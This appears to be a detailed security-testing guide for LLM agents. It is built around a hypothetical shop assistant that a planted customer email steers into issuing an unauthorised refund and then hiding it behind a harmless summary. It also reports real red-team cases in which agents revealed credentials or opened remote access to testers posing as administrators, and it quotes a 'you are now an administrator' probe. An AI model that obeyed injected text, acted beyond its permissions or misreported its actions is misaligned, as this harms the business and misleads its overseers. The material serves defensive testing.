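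Both approaches work only if a program can recognise success. It can easily detect a new file, a changed table or a request to an outside server. It would struggle with a draft email that promises a customer something the shop doesn't offer, because the text looks like any other draft. Human testers can save their time for sinks like that one. They also have to check that an outsider could plant the text, because a fuzzer may skip that step and feed the text straight to the agent.

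### From a customer's email to a refund

In a test copy of the shop's system, the tester buys a kettle for £60 with a test card and changes the order's date to four months ago. In this example, the shop accepts returns for 30 days, so nobody should refund the order. The tester then emails the support inbox from an outside account to ask how to clean the kettle. Further down in the email, the tester writes as though the shop has already agreed to refund the order and needs to complete the refund.

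A colleague playing the employee opens the email and asks the assistant, "What does this customer want to know?" This question gives the assistant no reason to issue a refund. If the colleague had asked it to handle the email, the shop could argue that the assistant had just misjudged a request. The table shows what the tester checks at each stage and what a successful attack would look like.

| Stage | Evidence | Result in this example |
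|---|---|---|
| The text enters a source | The message in the support inbox | The email arrives with the passage intact |
| The application retrieves it | The full text sent to the model | The passage appears after the employee's question |
| It steers the model | The model's raw output | The model calls the refund tool for £60, then writes a summary that mentions only the cleaning question |
| It has an effect at a sink | The payment service's records | The service returns £60 to the test card |

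The tester repeats the test with the passage removed from the email. If the assistant now answers the question without calling the refund tool, the passage probably caused the refund. One pair of runs isn't enough to confirm this, because a model may behave differently on the same input.

The access tests in the previous section would have missed this attack because their grid allows a support employee to make this refund. The £100 limit caps the loss if the payment service enforces it, which the tester can check by repeating the attack with a £150 order.

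If the model ignores the passage, the tester reports that the attack stopped at the third stage. The tester should add that a direct tool-call test for the same refund succeeded, so the shop knows that only the model's judgement prevented the refund.

The tester also looks at what the shop's staff would have noticed. The employee saw a summary about cleaning a kettle, and the refund log may name that employee as the person who issued the refund. Before closing the case, the colleague asks the assistant another harmless question and the tester checks the payment records again, because a passage that had no effect on the first answer could still cause a refund on the second.

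## How is a test programme organised?

The kettle test on the shop's system needed a test card, an outside email account, a colleague to play the employee, and access to the payment service's records. Someone at the shop has to approve and set up these things before testing starts. Security firms call one agreed piece of testing an engagement. A test programme is the series of engagements and automatic checks that an application's owner runs over its lifetime.

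The AI Exchange, the project that publishes *AI security testing* for OWASP, divides the work into eight steps, from setting objectives to retesting repairs. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), written for business leaders as well as security staff, covers similar ground in eleven activities. For the shop, the work might look like this:

| Stage | Who leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and scope | The shop's owner and the lead tester | A written list of what to test and what to leave alone |
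| Rules for live systems | Operations staff and the lead tester | Written permission, limits, and a contact who can stop the test |
| System documents | Developers | Diagrams, prompts and tool definitions |
| Threat model | Testers, with the developers' help | A ranked list of routes to try |
| Test copy and accounts | Developers and operations staff | Logins for each role, and invented customers |
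| Manual and automated tests | Testers | Evidence for each attempt |
| Report and debrief | Testers | Findings, including what nobody tested |
| Repair | Developers, while the owner decides which risks to accept | A changed application |
| Retest | Testers | Evidence that the repairs work |

### Objectives and scope

A useful objective specifies the harm to test for. For example, the shop might want to know whether anyone outside the support team can trigger a refund or obtain a customer's data. OWASP's red teaming guide advises everyone involved to agree on the scope early, because AI red teaming often includes tests for toxic or biased text. A shop that asks only for "an AI red team" could pay for a report on offensive replies that doesn't cover its refund tool.

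For an owner with several applications to test, the guide puts those that face customers, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions ahead of simple text classifiers. The support assistant handles customer data and pays out money, so it belongs near the top of the list even though only employees can log in.

The scope also lists exclusions. The shop can give permission only for systems it controls, so if another company runs the payment service, the testers need that company's consent or a stand-in for the service. A stand-in can record the refunds the assistant requests but can't show whether the real service enforces the £100 limit, so the scope should state that gap from the start.

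### Rules for live systems

Testers should run most attacks on a test copy of the application. The AI Exchange says this copy should have the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live application. If the developers run the copy under an administrator's account, the access tests will report faults that the live system doesn't have.

Testers may still need to check the live system, for example to see whether its browser protections match the copy's. The rules for live testing cover approved tools, data handling, emergency procedures and how to undo changes. The shop might allow lookups of invented customers, forbid real refunds, and name a manager who can stop the test at any hour.

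Planted text needs care on a live system because a malicious passage in the real help pages could steer the assistant for any employee who asks a related question. The tester records everything planted and removes it after the test from the source, the index, the caches and any saved memories.

The owner also decides whether to warn the security staff. If they know about the test, they won't mistake it for a real attack and shut down the shop's email, but the test can't measure whether they would have noticed it. If they aren't warned, at least one senior person should still know, so that somebody can tell the test from a real attack on the same day.

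### From test accounts to the retest

The access grid for the shop requires test accounts for at least a support employee, a support manager, a warehouse employee and an employee of another shop. A second support account is useful for checking whether one person's approval or cached search results reach another person, and a disabled account is useful for checking whether former staff can still get in.

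Before attacking a control, testers confirm that it works in normal use. Otherwise, as OWASP points out, they can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. They might check that a manager can approve a £150 refund and that an employee who openly asks for one is refused.

Automated tests suit repetitive work, such as checking the access grid or trying hundreds of rewordings of the same planted email. The AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with its own detector. In one example, a support ticket contains hidden instructions to fetch a database password and put it in the reply. The detector checks whether the password tool ran and whether any later tool call sent data outside. Manual testing is better for finding new attack chains, such as one that uses an approved website that will fetch any address it receives. Testers also run ordinary requests, because an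 assistant that refused every refund would pass all the refund attack tests but be useless.

If the testers find that strangers can read customers' orders, they should tell the shop that day instead of waiting for the report. The report gives the steps and evidence for each finding and how often the attack worked. At the debrief, the developers can point out mistakes, such as counting a refund as a successful attack when the payment service later cancelled it, and the testers correct the report.

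OWASP leaves other teams to make repairs and risk managers to decide which risks to accept. The testers then check the repairs. If the shop's developers responded to the kettle attack by adding a filter that recognises the tester's email, the original email would fail, but a reworded one might work. A good retest therefore includes new wordings, a direct tool-call test of the same refund, and a legitimate refund to check that the repair hasn't broken normal service.

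### Who has the skills?

For agents, OWASP's AI Exchange calls for a team with expertise in both machine learning and attacking computer systems. A tester who knows only models may keep trying prompts and never directly call a tool, such as one that issues refunds. A web security tester with no experience of models may give up after the model refuses the instructions in one test email. For RAG applications, the AI Exchange also calls for knowledge of search engineering, because many faults come from lost permissions or careless document processing and have little to do with the model.

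The red teaming guide's longer list of fields of expertise includes risk assessment, social science, ethics and technical writing. Ethics matters less in a test of who can obtain a refund, but clear writing matters a great deal because a developer has to reproduce the attack from the report.

Few people have all of these skills, but the testers can get help from the shop's staff. A support manager knows what a believable complaint looks like and which refunds would seem odd. A developer can quickly explain which service account a tool uses. The testers may be employees or an outside firm. Employees know the system and can test it every week, while outsiders have less reason to defend its design. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* project has published criteria that owners can use to judge providers and their tools when hiring a firm.

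### Open-book and closed-book tests

In an open-book test, the owner gives the testers internal documents and access to staff, while in a closed-book test they start with only what an outsider could find. Brauchler, writing for NCC Group, recommends open-book tests for applications with AI models. One reason is that models are slow and inconsistent and produce large amounts of text that somebody has to read.

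A tester with the refund tool's definition can find out in minutes whether the payment service enforces the limit. Testing a single attack route through the model can take hours. If each answer takes 20 seconds, trying 50 wordings of an attack ten times each takes almost three hours, not counting the time to read the answers.

Besides architecture documents, Brauchler asks for the system prompt, the structure of the model's input, and settings such as the seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. With a fixed seed, the same input often produces the same output, which makes an attack easier to reproduce. Testers who know these details may be able to build their own copy of the application and try variations of an attack on it at full speed. Brauchler warns that attackers who guess the details can do the same without alerting their victim.

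Interviews can also replace some experiments. Brauchler gives the example of adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes a model perform a different task at its owner's expense. This attack is hard to carry out outside a laboratory, so asking the architect what would prevent it takes less work than attempting it.

Because these testers know more than a real attacker might, their findings sometimes exaggerate how quickly an attacker would find a fault. But insiders already have much of this information, and outsiders can often extract it. Serpa and colleagues, for example, got most models to reveal a secret from the system prompt. The shop therefore needs a refund limit that still works when an attacker knows how to call the tool.

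Closed-book tests instead show how much an outsider could discover and whether anyone would notice. They also keep testers from being misled by the owner's documents. The ReLeak researchers found a way out of Copilot that Microsoft's documentation had ruled out. Outsiders also found EchoLeak and SearchLeak, so closed-book work can succeed against a complicated application.

Brauchler accepts that closed-book tests are possible, but they cover less for the same money. A closed-book test that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the application may be secure or the testers may have run out of time.

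For applications closely tied to a business's other systems, OWASP suggests a grey-box test, in which testers get partial information, or an assumed-breach test, which starts as though the attacker has already broken in. The direct tool-call test is a small assumed-breach test because the attacker already controls the model at the start. An owner who wants testing both with and without the documents can begin with a few days of closed-book testing and then hand them over. The closed-book testing has to come first because testers can't forget what they have read.

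### Four layers and a coverage target

OWASP's AI Exchange divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers. So that our example covers all four, suppose the shop adds a second agent that examines photos of damaged goods and tells the support assistant whether to pay a refund.

| Layer | Typical attacks | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Prompt injection and changes to the agent's goal | Email a complaint with a hidden request for a refund |
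| Tool execution | Forbidden calls and altered parameters | Call the refund tool directly for £150 |
| Infrastructure | Weak gateways, exposed keys and tampering with logs | Try to make the assistant delete the record of its own refund |
| Communication between agents | Altered messages and false identities | Send a forged approval that claims to come from the photo agent |

Only the first layer requires the tester to persuade a model. Testers can send crafted requests to the other three, which makes the results easier to reproduce. A list of single emails is not enough to test the first layer. The AI Exchange recommends testing long conversations separately, because an attack that fails on the model's first reply may succeed by the tenth. It also recommends testing the people who approve actions, for example with urgent wording or with so many requests that an employee stops reading them.

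Testing also covers ordinary web flaws. An attacker might use an MCP server to reach internal addresses or inject database commands, whatever the model does. OWASP's red teaming guide notes that Copilot exploits shown at the 2024 Black Hat conference mostly relied on weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model.

The AI Exchange recommends that the team set minimum coverage before testing starts, stating which layers it will test, how thoroughly, and with how many attack texts. The shop might require tests of all 44 cells of the access grid, plus 20 attack texts in each of three sources (customer emails, delivery notes and help pages), each run five times, for 3 × 20 × 5 = 300 attempts. Without a minimum, testers who find an interesting leak through email may spend the rest of the week on it and never test the delivery notes.

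Testers report anything they didn't reach as a finding. If the test copy had no checkout page, for example, they would report that nobody tested delivery notes. They list these gaps separately from confirmed faults, because something untested isn't necessarily vulnerable. The list keeps the owner from assuming that the untested parts passed, and it gives the next testers a place to start.

A coverage target can't guarantee good attacks. A tester could meet the shop's target with 300 weak attempts, so owners should ask to see the attack texts as well as the totals. The target also covers only the sources and tools that appear on the map.

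### What the main guides ask for

Three guides from 2025 cover this work, and they help with different parts of it. OWASP's red teaming guide, from January, is best for setting up a programme, with advice on teams, rules and reporting. It covers techniques mostly in short lists and describes itself as a high-level primer.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025), written with OWASP's AI Exchange, gives step-by-step tests for experienced testers. In one, the tester gives an agent extra permissions for a single task, then checks whether it still has them afterwards. In another, the tester delays the human response to an alert and checks whether the system escalates the alert.

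OWASP's AI Testing Guide is a catalogue of separate test cases. OWASP released version 1.0 in November, as Srivastava reports in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*.

| Guide | How it divides the work | Limits for testing an LLM application |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide | Model, implementation, system, and behaviour in use | Short on detailed procedures, and covers bias and toxic text as well as security |
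| Huang's guide for the Cloud Security Alliance | Twelve threat categories, such as hijacked permissions, poisoned memory and untraceable actions | Leaves out threat modelling, risk management, repairs and traditional application testing |
| OWASP's AI Testing Guide | 32 test cases: 14 for applications, 7 for models, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data | Many cases concern other subjects, such as bias and explainability |

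The shop could use the first guide to plan its engagement and take tests for its agents from the second. The most relevant cases in the third cover indirect prompt injection, limits on agents' behaviour, and plugins that exceed their boundaries. The shop would still need an ordinary application test, which Huang's guide deliberately excludes and the AI Exchange recommends alongside AI red teaming.

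Testers should also adapt Huang's sample prompts, because several of them ask the agent to bypass an approval step. If the agent refuses, the tester learns how the model responds but not whether the approval step works, which a direct call can test.

OWASP has since added the criteria for providers and a 2026 survey of tools, but its project page lists no second edition of the red teaming guide. The Cloud Security Alliance's page still offers the May 2025 release of its guide.

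These guides are voluntary. For official guidance, OWASP refers readers to three NIST documents: the AI Risk Management Framework, its profile for generative AI, and a set of secure development practices. The profile recommends that teams identify which stage of an application's life they are examining, whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider system, and where it comes from. In Singapore, the government agency IMDA has published a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers output testing, component testing and red teaming. Its focus is broader than security, so it can't replace a penetration test.

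A contract can also require testing. OWASP's example is Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, which requires start-ups to conduct red teaming that covers security.

### What automated tools can see

PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, automates attacks on models. The tester supplies attack prompts and a goal. PyRIT sends the prompts to the target, and can first translate or encode them to get past filters. In longer attacks, a second model reads each reply and writes the next message. A scorer, often another model, judges the replies, and PyRIT saves the whole exchange.

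The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found PyRIT strong at running thousands of prompts, holding long adversarial conversations and keeping records. Because PyRIT runs from ordinary Python code, developers can include it in the automatic checks on each new version of an application. The evaluators put its coverage at about 80% for testing how agents respond to malicious prompts, but only 40% for checking what agents actually do.

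The difference matters because PyRIT reads the model's replies and can't observe real tool calls by itself. In the kettle attack, the assistant issued a refund and then wrote a harmless summary about cleaning. A scorer that saw only the summary would record a failed attack. A scorer can also make the opposite error. In one of the evaluation's sample tests, the model is told that it is now an administrator and asked for the system override command. A model that invented a command would fail the test, even though nobody gained access.

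Testers can fix this by connecting PyRIT to the payment service's records, but they have to build the connection themselves. PyRIT also tests one target at a time, so it doesn't cover attacks that pass between agents. It doesn't look for ways around a login either. The evaluators add that it needs an expert to choose the attacks and interpret the results. Finding a model to write the attacks also takes work, because many models refuse.

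NVIDIA's garak is a scanner that sends known kinds of attack to a model and looks for failures. In its review of tools, OWASP found that garak worked with models from many providers, which makes it convenient for comparing candidates. The review credited both garak and PyRIT with testing direct prompt injection, but not indirect injection or dangerous output. Those two gaps would matter little in a simple chatbot, but they cover most of the shop's risks. The review's information dates from 2024, so testers should check what the current versions do.

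OWASP warns against relying too heavily on any tool's score. An application may pass yet be vulnerable to attacks the tool doesn't include, or fail because the tests were designed for a different kind of model. People also need to check a sample of the tool's verdicts. The access grid has fewer of these problems because the payment service either makes the payment or rejects it, and a short program can compare the result with the rule.

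### When to test

Testing can start before there is any code. At the design stage, a tester can go through the diagram with the developers and ask why the refund account needs to be able to refund any order in full. Limiting those refunds takes an hour's discussion at this stage, but may mean rebuilding the payment connection after release. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* places threat modelling in planning, scans of code and dependencies in development, and the guide's specific test cases before release.

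The engagement before release is the most thorough, because the parts are working together for the first time and no real customers are at risk. After that, the tests to repeat depend on what changed. A new model requires new attacks at the reasoning layer, since it may follow instructions that the old one ignored. The access checks should give the same results as before, but they are quick enough to run anyway. A new tool requires more work, because it adds a sink to the map, new cells to the grid, and perhaps a way to combine two tools that were harmless separately. A change to permissions or to the search index requires repeating the access tests, even if the model is the same.

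The model's supplier may update it, employees change jobs, and researchers publish new attacks, so the Cloud Security Alliance wants red teaming to become a continuous function. A permanent red team would cost a small shop more than the refunds it protects. The shop could instead run the access grid and a set of planted emails automatically every night, and hire testers once a year or before a major change.

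The nightly emails are a fixed list of attacks, so a clean run is weak evidence of safety against attackers who adapt. The shop should add new attacks as they appear and use the nightly run mainly to catch anything that has stopped working.

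## How are results measured when the model varies from run to run?

Suppose the shop's nightly tests include the kettle email. On Monday the assistant issues the refund, and on Tuesday it doesn't, although nothing has changed. Applications usually pick a model's words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different tool calls. A single run therefore can't show how often the attack works, or that it has stopped working.

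Variation between runs rarely affects tests of access checks. If the payment service pays a £150 refund without a manager's approval, that one payment proves the check is missing. One successful injection also proves that the attack is possible, but the owner needs to know how often it works. OWASP therefore asks testers to report rates for attacks on agents instead of a single pass or fail. The shop's report might list the missing check with the call that exposed it, and the kettle attack as "3 refunds in 60 runs".

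### How many runs are enough?

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 2% of the time (p = 2%) and a shop receives it 100 times (n = 100), the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Testers often find that every run was clean and want to know how high the attack's success rate, p, could still be. They usually solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the value of p at which n clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This value is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and it is close to 3/n unless n is small. After 60 clean runs, the success rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%.

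| Clean runs | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Rates estimated from a few successes are imprecise too. Three refunds in 60 runs give an estimated rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 14%. If the developers add a filter and the retest produces one refund in 60 runs, the filter may have helped, or the drop may be due to chance.

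The example in the previous section had 60 attack texts, each run five times. If all 300 attempts fail, the average success rate across those texts is probably below 1%. But five failures with a single text are consistent with a success rate as high as 45%, and an attacker would use the best text, not an average one. A sensible compromise is to run many texts a few times, then repeat the promising ones. The tester should estimate the success rate from the new runs only, because a text chosen for its early successes may have succeeded by chance.

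### When attempts are not independent

The formula goes wrong if the tester puts in an average over different attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment with five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The target was an agent running a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. With p = 57%, the formula predicts almost 100% after 25 attempts. The actual figure was lower because some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and retrying helps little with a task that almost never works. The tester should apply the formula to each attack separately.

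Two attacks can also have the same average success rate but pose different risks, which a report that gave only averages would hide. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used a search program to attack GPT-5 in 80 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal. They made four versions of each attack and ran each version six times. Attack texts tailored to one combination succeeded in 4.5% of runs, and reusable texts in 4.7%. But the tailored texts worked at least once in about 14% of the combinations, compared with 30% for the reusable ones.

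Attackers who adapt also break the independence assumption, because they learn from each failure. Suppose an attacker's first email has a 1% chance of success. Ten identical emails would have a 10% chance of at least one success. If the attacker instead improves each email so that its chance is one percentage point higher than the last, the chance of at least one success rises to 43%.

New attacks can succeed far more often than existing ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks against the Claude model on one set of office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack, and they also worked in three other simulated settings. The 3/n rule therefore bounds only the success rate of the attacks the tester ran, and someone may later write a better one. A tester can partly allow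 for this by giving a skilled attacker a fixed budget and reporting both the budget and the number of attempts before the first success.

The test setup can also make runs depend on each other. If the tester fixes the seed, 60 runs may be 60 copies of the same run. If nobody resets the order after a successful refund, the next attempt may fail because the shop has already refunded the kettle.

### What the report has to record

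A success rate describes a model in a particular application. *INFUSE*, the October 2026 benchmark, tested how much the harness matters (the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools). It took attacks that had worked in a simple harness and replayed them in two commercial coding agents. With the same model, task and attack, only 102 of 456 replays (22.4%) succeeded. Some of that drop may be due to selection, since an attack that worked once by luck would often fail on a second try in any harness. The test report should still name the harness.

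Cost limits can distort results too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, at 3.2%, but only because a cost limit cut its runs short. *INFUSE* warns against reading that figure as evidence of resistance to attack. Testers should therefore count unfinished runs separately from failed attacks.

For the kettle attack, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
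|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings for randomness, and dates of the test |
| Prompts | System prompt, employee's question and full text of the email |
| Tools and permissions | Three tools, and a refund account that can refund any order in full |
| Guardrails | Spam filter on, no injection filter |
| Limits | At most ten tool calls per request |
| Runs | 62 started, 60 finished, 3 succeeded, with the order reset each time |
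| Detection | Payment service's records show a refund to the test card |

Another tester can use this record to repeat the attack. If the rate has changed, they can check whether the setup differs before concluding that the model has improved.

### How to tell whether an attack succeeded

In the kettle test, a short program can determine definitively whether the attack worked by reading the payment service's records. The alternative is to have a second model, usually called a judge, read what the agent did and decide.

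Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a widely used benchmark for agents, checked the state of the simulated applications, for example whether money had moved, because they were concerned that a successful injection might also hijack a model acting as judge. This has since happened in experiments. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a small judging model.

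Judges also make ordinary mistakes. Hofer and colleagues compared a judge with AgentDojo's state checks. The judge identified every successful attack but also counted many failed ones as successes. Against GPT-5, only 29.4% of the successes it reported were real. The judge was given only the agent's first response and was used to guide the search for better attacks, so scoring the agent's intentions was reasonable, but its verdicts would have greatly overstated harm.

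Other judges have done much better. In *PISmith* (2026), which tests defences against prompt injection, human annotators agreed with the judge on 196 of 200 cases. That agreement is good enough for many purposes, but small error rates matter when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It would report about 30 successes, of which 10 would be real.

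State checks can also be wrong. In *INFUSE*, the state check and the judge disagreed on 10.8% of runs. In about three-quarters of these, only the judge reported a successful attack, often because the agent had started to follow the attacker without finishing. In the rest, only the state check reported one, often because the agent's work on its real task happened to match the attack pattern. *INFUSE* also found that a single judge missed 24 of 60 attacks that people had marked as successful, in a sample that deliberately included many hard cases. A majority vote of three models from different companies missed about 5%.

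A penetration tester can mostly rely on state checks, because the question is whether the application allowed the damage. But the check has to cover the right sink, since a program that checks only for refunds would miss a stolen address.

A judge is more useful when the damage is in free text, such as a draft reply that promises a customer something the shop doesn't offer. For such cases, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) limits the judge to a single yes-or-no question about text that ordinary code has already extracted, such as the emails sent to one recipient. The judge answers the question three times, and the majority decides. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, checks the final state first and uses a judge only for unclear runs. A human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 such runs. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had read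 the planted text before it stopped. The shop's tester could settle that by checking the saved model input.

### How serious is a finding?

The success rate doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack would do. Security teams usually rate that harm with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the assessor records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. The assessor then rates the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data, both in the flawed system and in systems beyond it.

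CVSS works well for scoring a missing permission check but less well for an injection, because it has no field for a measured success rate or for whether an agent acts without approval. OWASP's AI Exchange suggests ranking findings about agents by four more factors: how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. It doesn't assign numbers to these factors.

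Another OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), does produce a number. It released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor starts with the CVSS score and adds an uplift for the features of the agent:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

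The kettle attack gets a CVSS score of 5.3, or Medium. The attacker needs only an email address, the employee has to use the assistant in the normal way, and the direct damage is one false refund. The ten AIVSS factors might score as follows:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Refunds take effect without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | One tool can move money, and the other two only read |
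| Natural language | 1 | Ordinary text decides which tools run |
| Context | 0.5 | The assistant uses one case at a time |
| Unpredictability | 1 | Results vary, and the guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The refund log names the employee and leaves out the email |
| Memory | 0.5 | The conversation lasts until the case closes |
| Changing identity | 0 | Each tool has a fixed account |
| Other agents | 0 | None |
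| Self-modification | 0 | None |

These add up to 5. The tester has a working attack, so T is 0.97, and the uplift is 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.28. With no effective protection, M is 1, and the total is 7.58, which rounds to 7.6, or High.

Microsoft (2023) announced a simpler scheme that sorts flaws in AI systems into severity classes. Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user without the user's involvement, and Important if the user has to click something. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue, and extracting the system prompt is out of scope. The kettle email causes a refund in the employee's name with no click, so it would probably count as Critical. The employee has to ask the assistant a question, but so did the victims of EchoLeak, which Microsoft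 scored 9.3.

The same £60 refund is therefore Medium, High or Critical, depending on the scheme. Microsoft's classes don't depend on the amount of money, which makes sense for a company with millions of customers but less sense for one shop. AIVSS scores depend more on the application, but also heavily on the assessor's judgement. If the assessor decided that the shop had partial protections, the score would fall to 6.3, or Medium. AIVSS also places most findings towards the top of the scale. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are Critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS, so the AIVSS score may not help much in deciding which to fix first. OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking findings by small differences within a band.

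The shop also needs the facts behind the score. At a success rate of 5%, a customer who sends 20 emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one free kettle. The owner can compare that loss with the cost of fixing the flaw without using a severity scheme.

### Why a benchmark score does not certify an application

A benchmark gives developers a ready-made set of tests. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, and it measures three things:

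- how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- how many it completes correctly during an attack
- how often the attacker's goal succeeds

The first measure matters because an incompetent agent can seem secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried.

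AgentDojo is useful for comparing models or defences under the same conditions, but results vary a lot between its four settings. When Hofer and colleagues gave a small model a plain malicious instruction, the attack succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack setting and almost never in the office suite or travel agency settings. A shop's support assistant doesn't closely resemble any of the four, so it isn't clear which figure its owner should use.

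The results also depend on which attacks are tested. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, and it added new attacks, such as running a malicious program and stealing large amounts of data. The agent it tested often carried out these new attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so others could add attacks adapted to new defences.

AgentDojo is also a model evaluation with simulated tools, so even a perfect score can't show whether the shop's payment service checks the refund limit or whether its search index returns another shop's documents.

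The shop can still use AgentDojo's structure. The shop's developers could write five ordinary requests and four attacker goals, with a short program for each goal that checks the payment records or the tester's server. Testing each of the 20 combinations 60 times would take 1,200 runs. At 20 seconds a run, the set would take under seven hours, so the shop could run it overnight before switching to a new model.

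## What have tests of real applications found?

The best evidence of which mistakes developers make comes from testers of real applications who publish the faults they repeatedly find. Most describe these faults without counting them, and the firms that publish counts usually sell testing.

### NVIDIA's findings from 2024 to 2026

The chipmaker NVIDIA's red team tests AI systems before deployment, and three of its public accounts show which faults have persisted. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk at the Black Hat conference, listed flaws the team saw while helping to test and secure dozens of LLM systems. RAG applications were over-represented because they were among the most common kinds the team encountered.

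In October 2025, NVIDIA reported that its three most significant findings from dozens of applications were running code written by the model, setting insecure permissions on RAG data, and displaying links or images that leak data. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) covers six months of tests on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested, but most were connected to a chat program.

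| Fault | 2024 talk | 2025 summary | 2026 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application runs code the model wrote | Seen in plugins | One of three leading findings | One of four recurring failures |
| People can reach things they shouldn't | Wrong permissions on confidential documents | One of three leading findings | Agents answered people who had no reason to use them |
| Data can leave for an outside server | Markdown links | One of three leading findings | No limits on agents' outgoing connections |
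| Secrets are within the model's reach | A warning, not a listed finding | Not in the top three | Passwords and tokens in plain text |

The first three faults still appear even though the kind of application has changed, but some have become easier to exploit. In 2024, Harang described an application that checked whether a question was on topic, had a model write Python code to answer it, and ran the code in a restricted form of Python. The attack text needed separate layers to pass the topic check, shape the application's intermediate steps and the model's code, and escape the restrictions. The application also returned its intermediate results to the user, including the guardrail's. Harang's short-term remedy was to block the release.

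Many of the 2026 agents already had a tool for running commands, so the testers often only had to ask them to use it. The testers said they were debugging or were administrators, and the agents regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. When a direct request failed, the testers sometimes gave the agent ordinary-looking tasks designed to produce errors. They worked through the errors with it and eventually pretended to discover that its credentials were the cause, and the agent then showed them the credentials.

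Several agents held the credentials of individual employees but answered any authorised user of the company's internal network. This was the most common failure, and testers could exploit it without persuading the agent. Agents that ignored strangers were much harder to test. Limits on outgoing connections also slowed the testers down, because they had to do everything through the agent and start again when it began refusing. This evidence is informal, but it comes from the testers whom these controls hindered.

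In the talk, Harang also described two leaks that are easy to miss. In one, an application refused to discuss a secret project. It replied that it had found nothing when asked about "project c" or "project cass", but that it couldn't discuss the subject when asked about "project cassiterite", which confirmed the name. In the other, an employee used a RAG application to summarise notes on job candidates. The summary went only to the employee, but the company running the model logged large parts of the notes. A tester who checked only the application's output to users would miss this second leak.

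NVIDIA's accounts don't include failure rates. The four failures of 2026 are what the team typically saw "when an agent proved exploitable", and NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents withstood the tests. The team also tests systems before release, so some of these flaws never reached the public. NVIDIA also has a product to promote, since the remedies it suggests include its own sandbox software. Still, a company gains little by announcing that its own testers keep finding the same flaws.

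### Do other testers find the same faults?

Microsoft's red team reached similar conclusions from a larger set of products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) draws on more than 80 exercises. Simple attacks, such as prompts written by hand, often worked as well as or better than the mathematical methods common in research. The team also found ordinary security flaws that had little to do with a model. One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, which let an attacker upload a malicious video that made the application send requests to internal systems. Many of the exercises covered harmful content as well as security flaws, so the 100 products are not a sample of penetration tests.

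NCC Group's evidence comes from outside clients. Brauchler reported in 2025 that the firm had surveyed dozens of AI applications and that many developers used guardrails as their main security control. This let attackers gain access to the data of other users at the same privilege level and to functions reserved for people with more authority. Brauchler's summary gives no count of either kind.

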